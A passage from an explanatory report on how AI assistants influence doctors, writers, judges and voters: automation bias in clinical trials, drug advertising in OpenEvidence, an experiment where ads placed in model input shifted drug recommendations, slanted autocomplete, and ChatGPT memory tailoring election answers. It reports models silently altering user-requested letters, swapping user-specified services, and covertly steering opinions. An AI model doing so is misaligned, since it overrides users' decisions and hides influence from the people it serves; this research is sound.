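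The remedy leaves ChatGPT's text unchanged and adds a second opinion from three other models, shown as a coloured light. This should work well when one model makes a mistake that the others don't. But if all of them learned the same outdated guideline, the light could reassure the doctor about a wrong answer. Whoever chooses the three models and sets the colours also gains some influence over the diagnosis.

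### What happens outside the trials

Wrong advice does much less damage when it is rare. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted the model's error, and did worse as a result, in 12 of those 120, which is 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and 0.2% of all readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, put the frequency of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more common but seemed to make the errors more severe.

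The best evidence against strong influence comes from a trial at two hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,069 patients were randomly assigned either to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or to go straight in. PreA asked about symptoms for three or four minutes, then wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were more than a minute, or 28.7%, shorter with PreA.

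The team then checked whether the reports had changed what the doctors wrote. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the clinical notes which patients had used PreA. Notes on patient history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

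That conclusion goes too far, because nobody put errors into PreA's reports. The reports substantially agreed with the doctors' notes on 66.7% of diagnoses and disagreed in only a few per cent of cases. The rest of the notes were blank. If a report is right, a doctor who copies it and a doctor who thinks independently will write much the same thing. The trial therefore shows that a reasonably good chatbot didn't visibly distort care in two busy hospitals. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a bad report. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those singled out its diagnostic suggestions.

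Doctors tend to describe the influence as limited. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, eight of whom used AI daily. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three acknowledged that a chatbot had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. Several said they feel more tempted to accept an answer they can't judge because they work alone, without the senior colleague they could have phoned in a hospital. Most had caught chatbots making things up, but they relied on their own knowledge to notice, which helps least in the unfamiliar cases where they most want advice.

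### When deferring to AI helps patients

Accepting AI advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and on some tasks AI is now right far more often than doctors are. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of physicians, ask for information step by step and order tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it solved 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians would have more than doubled their score on the journal cases if they had adopted the system's answer every time.

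The comparison somewhat favors the AI because specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study tested generalists working alone, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. The exchanges were simulated in writing, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the study measured correct diagnoses, not patients' outcomes. The 47-point gap is still large, and most of it doesn't depend on Microsoft's elaborate panel, since OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the journal cases by itself.

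Doctors often fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test why. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, although the combination still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

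Screening provides stronger evidence because it comes from real patients. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. If doctors were told to distrust all AI advice, some patients would therefore miss an early diagnosis. Patients need doctors who follow good advice and reject bad advice, and greater trust in AI does not guarantee both. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians distrusted 52.9% of the correct outputs from one AI system and only 4.6% of those from a more trusted, agentic one, but they trusted about a quarter of the wrong outputs from each.

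Relying on AI for a long time may also weaken doctors' ability to check its advice. Before AI became routine at four Polish centres, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study had no randomised control group and something else may have changed over those months.

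### Could a deliberate slant spread the same way?

Trained physicians adopted some of CORA's errors, which were accidental. Researchers planted the ChatGPT errors deliberately, to test the doctors, and had no product to sell. They only had to change the text that passed between the model and the doctor. A company that runs a medical assistant can do that too, through the system prompt or the choice of sources. It seems likely that advice slanted to serve somebody's interest could reach patients the same way, but this is an inference, because none of these trials tested such advice.

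Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

A commercial slant could be harder to catch than these errors. If two drugs are both acceptable and an assistant consistently mentions one first, no rubric would mark the doctor's choice as wrong, and a traffic light based on accuracy would not turn red. But doctors have firm habits about drugs they prescribe every week, so they might resist a slant there more than they resist a wrong answer to a puzzling case. A hospital could also check its prescribing records for a sudden shift. The possibility deserves testing soon because drug advertising already pays for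 some medical assistants, including OpenEvidence.

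## Medical assistants paid for by drug advertising

OpenEvidence is an AI assistant for doctors. A doctor types in a question or describes a patient's symptoms, and within seconds gets a summary of likely diagnoses or suitable treatments, with links to the research behind it. The company licenses material from leading medical journals. The app is free for doctors because drug and medical-device companies buy advertisements in it. A drug company can therefore reach a doctor while the doctor is choosing between its drug and a rival's.

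### How OpenEvidence reached most American doctors

OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians, roughly two-thirds of the total, were using it in spring 2026, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* puts the share at 65%, up from 50% about seven months earlier. Physicians asked it about 30 million questions in May, according to Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. By October the number had passed 42 million, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

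These are the company's own counts. The career information service Offcall surveyed 1,000 physicians in 2025 and found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. Even that lower, older figure would make OpenEvidence one of the most widely used assistants in any profession.

OpenEvidence spread mostly because doctors recommended it to each other. Anyone with the identification number that the US government issues to licensed health professionals can sign up, so no hospital has to approve or buy it. Executives at Mount Sinai, a large New York health system, learned in a 2025 meeting with the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced that it would link to OpenEvidence from its electronic patient records. Doctors who had signed up on their own had accepted the advertising before their employer could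 set any conditions.

OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in April 2026, for a stated reason unrelated to advertising. Users there now see a screen on which the company cites "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems", according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. The company named the EU's AI Act among the rules that concerned it, although the Act doesn't bind the UK.

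The app's effect on treatment is less clear than the number of doctors who use it. A Mayo Clinic study of five patient cases found that its recommendations were accurate but had only a limited effect on treatment decisions, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026). Five cases are too few to settle the question, and Avvenire points out that the Mayo Clinic is an investor in the company.

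### What separates the advertisements from the answers

The app shows advertisements during the five seconds or so that a doctor waits for a reply. They are short videos matched to what the doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The company told the *New York Times* that 5% of questions come with an advertisement.

Realtid reports that the company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertising in 2026. If doctors asked 42 million questions every month and 5% of them carried an advertisement, that would be about 25 million questions over the year, and advertisers would be paying $16 to $20 for each. The true figure is probably higher, since doctors asked fewer questions earlier in the year, unless the company has raised the 5% since June. Advertisers evidently think that a few seconds of a doctor's attention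 when the doctor asks a question can change what the doctor prescribes.

OpenEvidence's advertising policy (2024) promises that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to influence" its answers. It says that "fully unconnected systems" answer questions and display advertisements, and it promises to mark advertisements clearly. But the app needs to know the doctor's question to pick a relevant video, so the systems can't be fully unconnected. The answers' independence depends on nothing passing from the advertisement to the model.

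Doctors have to take this largely on trust. The policy does not provide for an outside audit, and the company reserves the right to change it at any time. The policy also permits "native advertisements", which usually means advertisements designed to resemble the material around them, and lets advertisers link to sponsored pages within the app. A doctor with an account could test part of the promise by asking the same treatment question many times and comparing the replies shown with and without an advertisement. This would reveal whether an advertisement affected the answer beside it, but would miss a slant in favour of an advertiser that was present in every answer.

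Even if advertising never affects an assistant's answers, it can still influence the doctor. For example, a doctor might watch a video promoting one heart drug and then read a neutral reply that lists it among four suitable drugs. Because the video is labeled as an advertisement and the doctor can ignore it, this is ordinary advertising and much less troubling than a hidden instruction to the model. But unlike the medical journals in which doctors have seen drug advertisements for decades, an assistant can match the advertisement to the patient the doctor is treating.

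### An experiment with advertisements in the model's input

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, based mainly at Mount Sinai's medical school, tested what could happen if advertisements did reach the model. They published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, and *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the design. The team gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received some cases alone and some with a real drug advertisement immediately before them. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the advertisement.

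In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, the Swiss doctor Jeannot (2026) describes four experiments in which the team collected 258,559 responses. In the main test, the model had to choose one of four named drugs. The advertisement was clearly labelled and described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

Without the advertisement, the models chose the promoted drug 35% of the time. With it, they chose that drug 47.6% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations, that means:

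- 350 for the promoted drug without advertising
- 476 with advertising, an increase of 126
- 524 for the other three drugs, down from 650

The advertiser therefore received roughly one in five of the recommendations that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. About a quarter of the 476 recommendations were made only because of the advertisement, and a reader could not tell which ones from an individual answer.

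The calculation assumes an advertisement before every question. If an assistant put advertisements into the model's input for only 5% of questions, 50 of the 1,000 would be affected and the advertisers would gain about six recommendations in total. At that rate, a service that handled a million such questions a month would produce about 6,300 altered recommendations.

### Why the shift stayed among acceptable drugs

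The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations between treatments that a doctor could reasonably prescribe. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or for drugs that were plainly worse for the patient. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* suggests that advertising has the most influence where the medical evidence allows more than one choice.

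That is plausible because the same change in odds affects the model's picks more when it is about equally likely to pick either drug than when it almost always picks one of them. The rise from 35% to 47.6% multiplies the odds that a model picks the promoted drug by about 1.7. If an advertisement had the same effect on the odds in every case, the model would pick a drug 63% of the time that it would otherwise pick half the time. It would pick a drug only 1.7% of the time that it would otherwise pick 1% of the time, and that increase is hard to detect.

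In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the promoted drug without the advertisement and always chose it with it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure. Even a weak effect could produce such complete reversals, because a model may choose the same drug on every run while only slightly favouring it. A small influence can then change all of its answers.

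Two suitable drugs can still differ in price, side effects or how often the patient has to take them, and an advertisement is a poor reason to choose between them. Omar said the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations" because the answers still looked medically sound. Doctors prone to automation bias would have even less reason to question such answers than to question the errors that researchers have planted in trials.

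### Differences between developers

Some models moved much further than others. Inc. Russia reports averages for each developer from an earlier version of the paper, and Jeannot gives results for individual models from the published version.

| Developer | Average shift, earlier version | Shift by model, published version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29.8 points | More than 20 points for all three Gemini models |
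| OpenAI | 10.9 points | From 3 to 18 points |
| Anthropic | About 2 points | No clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models |

Few actual products therefore match the overall figure of 12.6 points. A hospital that built an assistant on one of the Gemini models and let advertisements into its input could expect well over 200 extra recommendations per 1,000 for the advertiser, while one that used a recent Claude model might see almost none. The team tested versions available in February 2026, and developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking may have changed. But the spread shows that susceptibility to advertising varies between language models, so developers can probably reduce it in training, whether or not those whose models scored lowest set out to do so.

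### How rarely the answers mentioned the advertisement

Some of the tests let the models explain their choice in their own words, and only 29.9% of these answers mentioned the advertisement. Jeannot reports that the rate ranged from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The advertisement didn't change the models' stated confidence.

Answers that chose the promoted drug included 52.7% of the claims in the advertisement, compared with 19.4% in the other answers, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). Part of this gap is unsurprising, because anyone who recommends a drug will mention its benefits, and an honest advertisement lists the same benefits. Still, a reader who sees those claims in an assistant's answer will probably take them for the assistant's own assessment of the evidence, when they may come directly from the seller.

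The experiment was a simulation with one advertisement and one question per conversation. It did not test OpenEvidence or any other specialised medical tool, or measure whether a changed recommendation altered a prescription, a patient's decision or anyone's health. If OpenEvidence keeps its two systems apart as it promises, the mechanism in the experiment can't operate there.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and other general assistants

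Patients can also bring an assistant's preference to a doctor's appointment. In a November 2026 survey of 3,379 American physicians by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, about three-quarters said that more of their patients had arrived with a diagnosis or treatment plan from an AI over the previous six months, according to Inc. Russia. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) warns that advertising could affect which clinicians, tests and treatments such patients choose.

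OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertising in ChatGPT. It said that advertisements would be labeled, appear below the answer and not influence its content. It also said that it would not show them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, or to users it believed to be under 18. Under these rules, a question about heart failure should bring up no drug advertisements, a stricter approach than OpenEvidence's.

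The health rule depends on which questions the company counts as health questions. A question about chest pain clearly qualifies, but a question about sleeping better or choosing running shoes for sore knees could be classified either way, and a supplement seller would want to advertise next to it. The rule on answers could become harder to keep as advertising grows more interactive. If a user asks the assistant about an advertisement on the screen, the model needs the advertisement's text to reply, so that text becomes part of its input, much as it did in the experiment. Promotional material can also arrive through web search, when the assistant reads a manufacturer's page that carries no advertising label.

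Removing every advertisement wouldn't make the answers neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient, without any paid placement in the conversation. In a simulation, the models' choices substantially raised spending on medicines. Years of marketing may have made some brands so prominent online that the models learned to name them first. The 35% baseline used to measure the effect of one advertisement in the Mount Sinai experiment may therefore reflect earlier advertisements.

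So far there is little evidence that companies deliberately steer health answers for money. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found only two studies of the question in consumer health. Neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out. The review found clearer signs of steering in other fields. In one study of code generation, models silently replaced a service the user had specified with another provider's.

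### Proposals to keep advertising out of medical answers

The Mount Sinai team recommends that developers and health systems test their assistants with and without promotional material, disclose when a model has received any, and keep it separate from clinical advice. Separation is the strongest measure, because a model can't respond to text it never receives. Outsiders could use the tests to check whether the separation works. Disclosure does less, because a doctor who learns that the model was given an advertisement for a drug knows the answer might favor that drug, but not whether the model would have recommended it anyway.

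Users can also partly protect themselves by asking the assistant to compare the options in a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models and found that such a request, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the effect of sponsorship in every one. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and it helps only users who already suspect that someone has paid for the recommendation.

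Jeannot advises doctors to ask the assistant what the alternatives are and why it recommended one over the others. He also suggests checking its sources and choosing a tool without sponsored content. Asking for alternatives seems useful for the same reason as the table. Checking sources is less likely to help here, because when several drugs are acceptable, each will have respectable studies supporting it. The reasons the model gives may also come from the advertisement.

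In a June 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Singh and Mello called for health systems and professional organisations to oversee advertising in AI tools that support clinical decisions, according to a summary on Populer. This would suit the way OpenEvidence has spread, because an individual doctor has no bargaining power over a free app, but a health system about to link it to thousands of patient records could demand test results or a version without advertisements first.

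According to EBSCO, the article also discusses tools that show advertising alongside material that earns doctors continuing education credits. About twenty years ago, an article in *JAMA* addressed a similar conflict, recommending that drug makers stop directly funding doctors' continuing education. EBSCO credits this and similar efforts with ending the practice. EBSCO sells a clinical reference tool that competes with OpenEvidence, so it has an interest in the argument.

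OpenEvidence replies that advertising lets it serve every health professional for free, including those in small practices that could not afford what a large hospital buys. The *New York Times* found that doctors in small and rural practices valued the app. These doctors have fewer colleagues to consult than doctors in a teaching hospital, so some of their patients might get worse care if a ban on advertising put the app behind a subscription.

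However, $400 million to $500 million a year divided among 650,000 doctors is only about $615 to $770 each. Large health systems could pay that, and a public or charitable subsidy could cover small practices. OpenEvidence could also stay free but refuse to show a drug's advertisement on questions where that drug is one of the options. It would lose some revenue, because drug companies probably pay most for those placements.

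## Slanted drafting help and summaries

Doctors can see the drug advertisements in a medical assistant, but most requests to assistants involve no seller or debate. People ask an assistant to finish a sentence, write a letter or summarize a text, and the response stresses some points and leaves out others. Experiments published in 2026 found that slanted help of this kind can shift users' opinions, usually without their noticing.

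### A writing assistant that favours one side

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, in a project led from Cornell University, published two experiments in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another wrote with autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. As these participants typed, they saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose.

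On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote unaided. Because the scale spans four points, this equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 10 in the AI Security Institute's experiment with political chatbots. The topics and methods differ too much to rank the two effects, but autocomplete is evidently not a weak form of influence.

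The fixed list of arguments moved opinions less than autocomplete did, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. But participants read the list once, before they started writing, whereas suggestions kept appearing while they wrote. The comparison doesn't show whether repetition, timing or the act of writing caused the larger shift.

About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse, so they are not a random sample. If they refused mainly because they disagreed with the suggestions, comparing them with the unaided group would understate how much the assistant shifted their opinions.

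In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions, then weeks later had each write about one of four topics with or without suggestions from GPT-4. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who received suggestions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

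Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The experiments don't show that autocomplete could do this, since the researchers measured opinions soon after participants wrote the essay and nobody knows how long the shift lasts. The researchers also created the slant themselves, so the results show what a developer or deployer could do with a few lines of instructions, not what any email program does now.

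### Why warnings didn't help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying, "Nothing helped." The experiment could have missed a small benefit because participants were spread over four topics and several groups, but a large one should have been visible. The result surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

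Warning people to look for false claims may not protect them from slanted autocomplete, because every suggestion can be true and the slant lies in which points come up. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works. The researchers asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. The writers then stopped looking for ideas of their own and started judging whether they agreed with the assistant's. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so they were still writing about the assistant's topic.

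Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which a slanted version of GPT-3 shifted opinions about social media. The odds that someone wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis left out text accepted from the assistant. Some of this link may exist because the writer's choice of topic prompted the suggestions, since autocomplete continues whatever the writer has started. But people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. The writers hadn't chosen which assistant they got, so their own interests can't explain that difference.

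The writers also felt in control. One told the interviewers, "I have my free will, I hope," and added that they could always change the text. Someone who feels this way has little reason to act on a warning. If they do, they will probably check each sentence more carefully and find nothing wrong.

A warning about the bias may also come too late if the person has already finished the essay. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or find the arguments they have just used easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, but a late warning could fail under any of them.

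Knowing about an influence has failed to stop it in other settings too. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played. Compared with people who had received neutral feedback, those participants still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent.

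These results weaken the case for relying on disclosure. Telling users about a slant makes the influence less hidden, and so less manipulative by most definitions, but their opinions may shift just as much. A company could therefore disclose the slant as required and still keep nearly all of its influence.

Writing before turning to AI may help more. Naaman uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows where the idea came from. Helming and Marsh's guidelines for officials include the same step. Bhat and colleagues suggest using autocomplete only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that could change the topic or stance to a sidebar. Williams-Ceci wonders whether alerts would work if they appeared beside each biased suggestion. These ideas still need testing, but writing a few lines first takes little effort.

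### Letters that changed the writer's decision

An assistant can also alter a decision that the user has already made. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 American adults played investors with $10,000 in a startup. Each worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the company to others. When the lead investor pulled out most of its money, the participants chose to withdraw theirs and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and 60 participants received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, with nothing marking the change.

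Forty-five of the 60 sent that letter, though 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but the letter may not have changed all of their minds, because 26 of the 60 people who got the letter they had asked for also preferred suspension afterwards. Participants who got the altered letter rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision than those who got ordinary help did.

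When the assistant openly questioned the decision before drafting anything, between 47% and 60% of participants sent a letter, compared with 88% when it simply complied. Every letter sent after this questioning still carried out the cancellation, whereas the silently changed letters carried out a different action. No real money was at stake, and participants could not edit the letter themselves, so people may catch more silent changes in real work.

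Yang also tested six real models by having each discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement. Of the 197 drafts the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested. Most of those kept the decision but softened the message, for instance by adding an apology. An executive might welcome the softer message, but an apology could also be a written admission of fault by the company.

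### Judges who draft with AI

Judges are a good test of whether expertise protects people from slanted drafts, because they write for a living and their decisions bind others. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The judges who replied may be more interested in AI than those who didn't.

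Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes decides the case and then has AI draft the ruling. Deciding first should protect him, as writing first protects Naaman. But participants in the startup experiment had also decided first, so he still needs to compare the draft with his decision.

The largest trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to groups with or without JudgeGPT, an assistant built on the country's statutes and court rulings. Judges with access wrote opinions that contained more AI-generated text, but there was little evidence that this changed religious or gender bias in their language. Courts where more judges had both the assistant and training in using it resolved more cases, and their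 rate of appeals fell slightly.

This is reassuring about two kinds of bias in an assistant that nobody had deliberately slanted. An assistant could lean in other ways, for example towards landlords or prosecutors, and the main results don't show how judges would respond to a draft with that slant. Evidence on this is thin, and some of the closest comes from older studies without AI. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. In another, the listed price swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the agents were less willing to admit it. Requarth adds that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

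### Default summaries of two historical events

In these writing experiments, researchers chose the slant. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI summaries written without a requested slant. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o had been told to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

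Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

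The default summary moved opinions by 0.14 SD, a small effect and about half that of the deliberately liberal summary. If you picked one reader of the default summary and one Wikipedia reader at random, the first would be more liberal about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The finding is also fragile, because Shu and colleagues detected no effect of the default summary in any group when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical check gave moderate evidence that the default summary had no effect within these groups. The liberal version, by contrast, moved all three groups by about 0.2 points.

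AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* quotes a comment that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Each participant read only two summaries, though, so the experiment can't show whether the effects add up or fade.

Avoiding AI summaries could also mean learning less. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on tests of the facts than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts. A student might therefore learn more from the AI summary but also pick up a slight slant from it.

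### Election answers that vary with the user

Everyone who read the default summary of the strike read the same text, but an assistant with memory can give each user a different slant. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) measured this in the four days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each person's own account about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

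ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. The repeats show how much two answers differ by chance, so the team could check whether turning memory on made them differ more. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. Any political lean in a rater should have affected all four answers about equally and largely dropped out of the comparison.

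With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations (SD) towards the user's party. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican figure alone could be due to chance. In 19% of comparisons, the answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party, and in 14% it was at least one point further away, a net difference of only about five answers in every 100.

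These standard deviations describe differences between answers, while those in the history experiment describe differences between people's opinions, so the similar figures don't mean similar effects. The audit measured only the answers users received, so it can't show whether those answers changed their minds.

Raters found that ChatGPT outright told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Turning memory on didn't change the tone towards each candidate or the political lean of the cited websites. The slant seems to come from emphasis, so checking only for endorsements would have missed nearly all of it. For Democrats, turning memory on cut the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%.

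Memory made the most difference to answers about local election news, such as what had happened at a rally. Tailoring these answers is harder to defend than tailoring voting advice. A voter who says living costs matter most has a reason to want advice that addresses them, but what happened at a rally doesn't depend on who asks. Princeton CITP describes the analysis as preliminary and says the numbers may change.

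Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found a larger effect on sources in a more artificial test. Six models answered questions about the midterms in 3,000 trials, always from the same search results, while Hagar changed a short memory about the user. The models cited sources further to the right when the memory identified the user as a Republican. They also did so when the memory described the user as distrusting mainstream media, and in that case their citation rate for sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims rose by 6.3 percentage points.

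Hagar wrote the user's politics directly into the memory, while ChatGPT's memory contained only what people had happened to mention. This may explain why the Princeton team saw no such change in sources. In both cases, answers could become slanted without anyone at the developer choosing a side. The user supplied the direction of the slant, often unknowingly, and the developer decided that memory could affect political answers. Users can switch memory off, but few are likely to suspect that it affects an answer about a rally.

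### What to compare an answer with

Each of these studies measured slant against a different baseline. The *Science Advances* team compared people who had AI help with people who had none. This is a sound way to measure influence, but it can't show whether the assistants in everyday use are slanted. Princeton CITP compared ChatGPT with and without memory, which isolates the effect of memory but would miss any slant present in both versions.

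Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia for comparison, but its editors also have to choose what to include. The gap of 0.1 points could mean that GPT-4o leaned left, that the Wikipedia text leaned right, or both. The team also found that GPT-4o tended to give similar events a liberal framing, which suggests that the model leaned left, but calling a framing liberal also depends on what one counts as neutral.

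Another option is to compare a summary with the text it summarises. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models this way and found that the summary changed the tone of the source in about 22% of cases, for example by making a neutral news interview sound negative. This method works when there is a single source, but a faithful summary of a one-sided press release will score well even though it is also one-sided.

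Anyone summarizing a strike has to choose whether to cover the strikers' grievances, the disruption to the city, or both, and which to put first. Giving each side equal space isn't neutral if one side has much better evidence. Rules that require neutral models therefore need to specify a baseline, or a supplier can pick whichever one makes its model look balanced. For an election, an auditor can swap the candidates' parties and check that the treatment stays the same. The Seattle strike has no counterpart to swap in, so the auditor has to specify a comparison text and defend the choice.

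## Open and hidden political persuasion by chatbots

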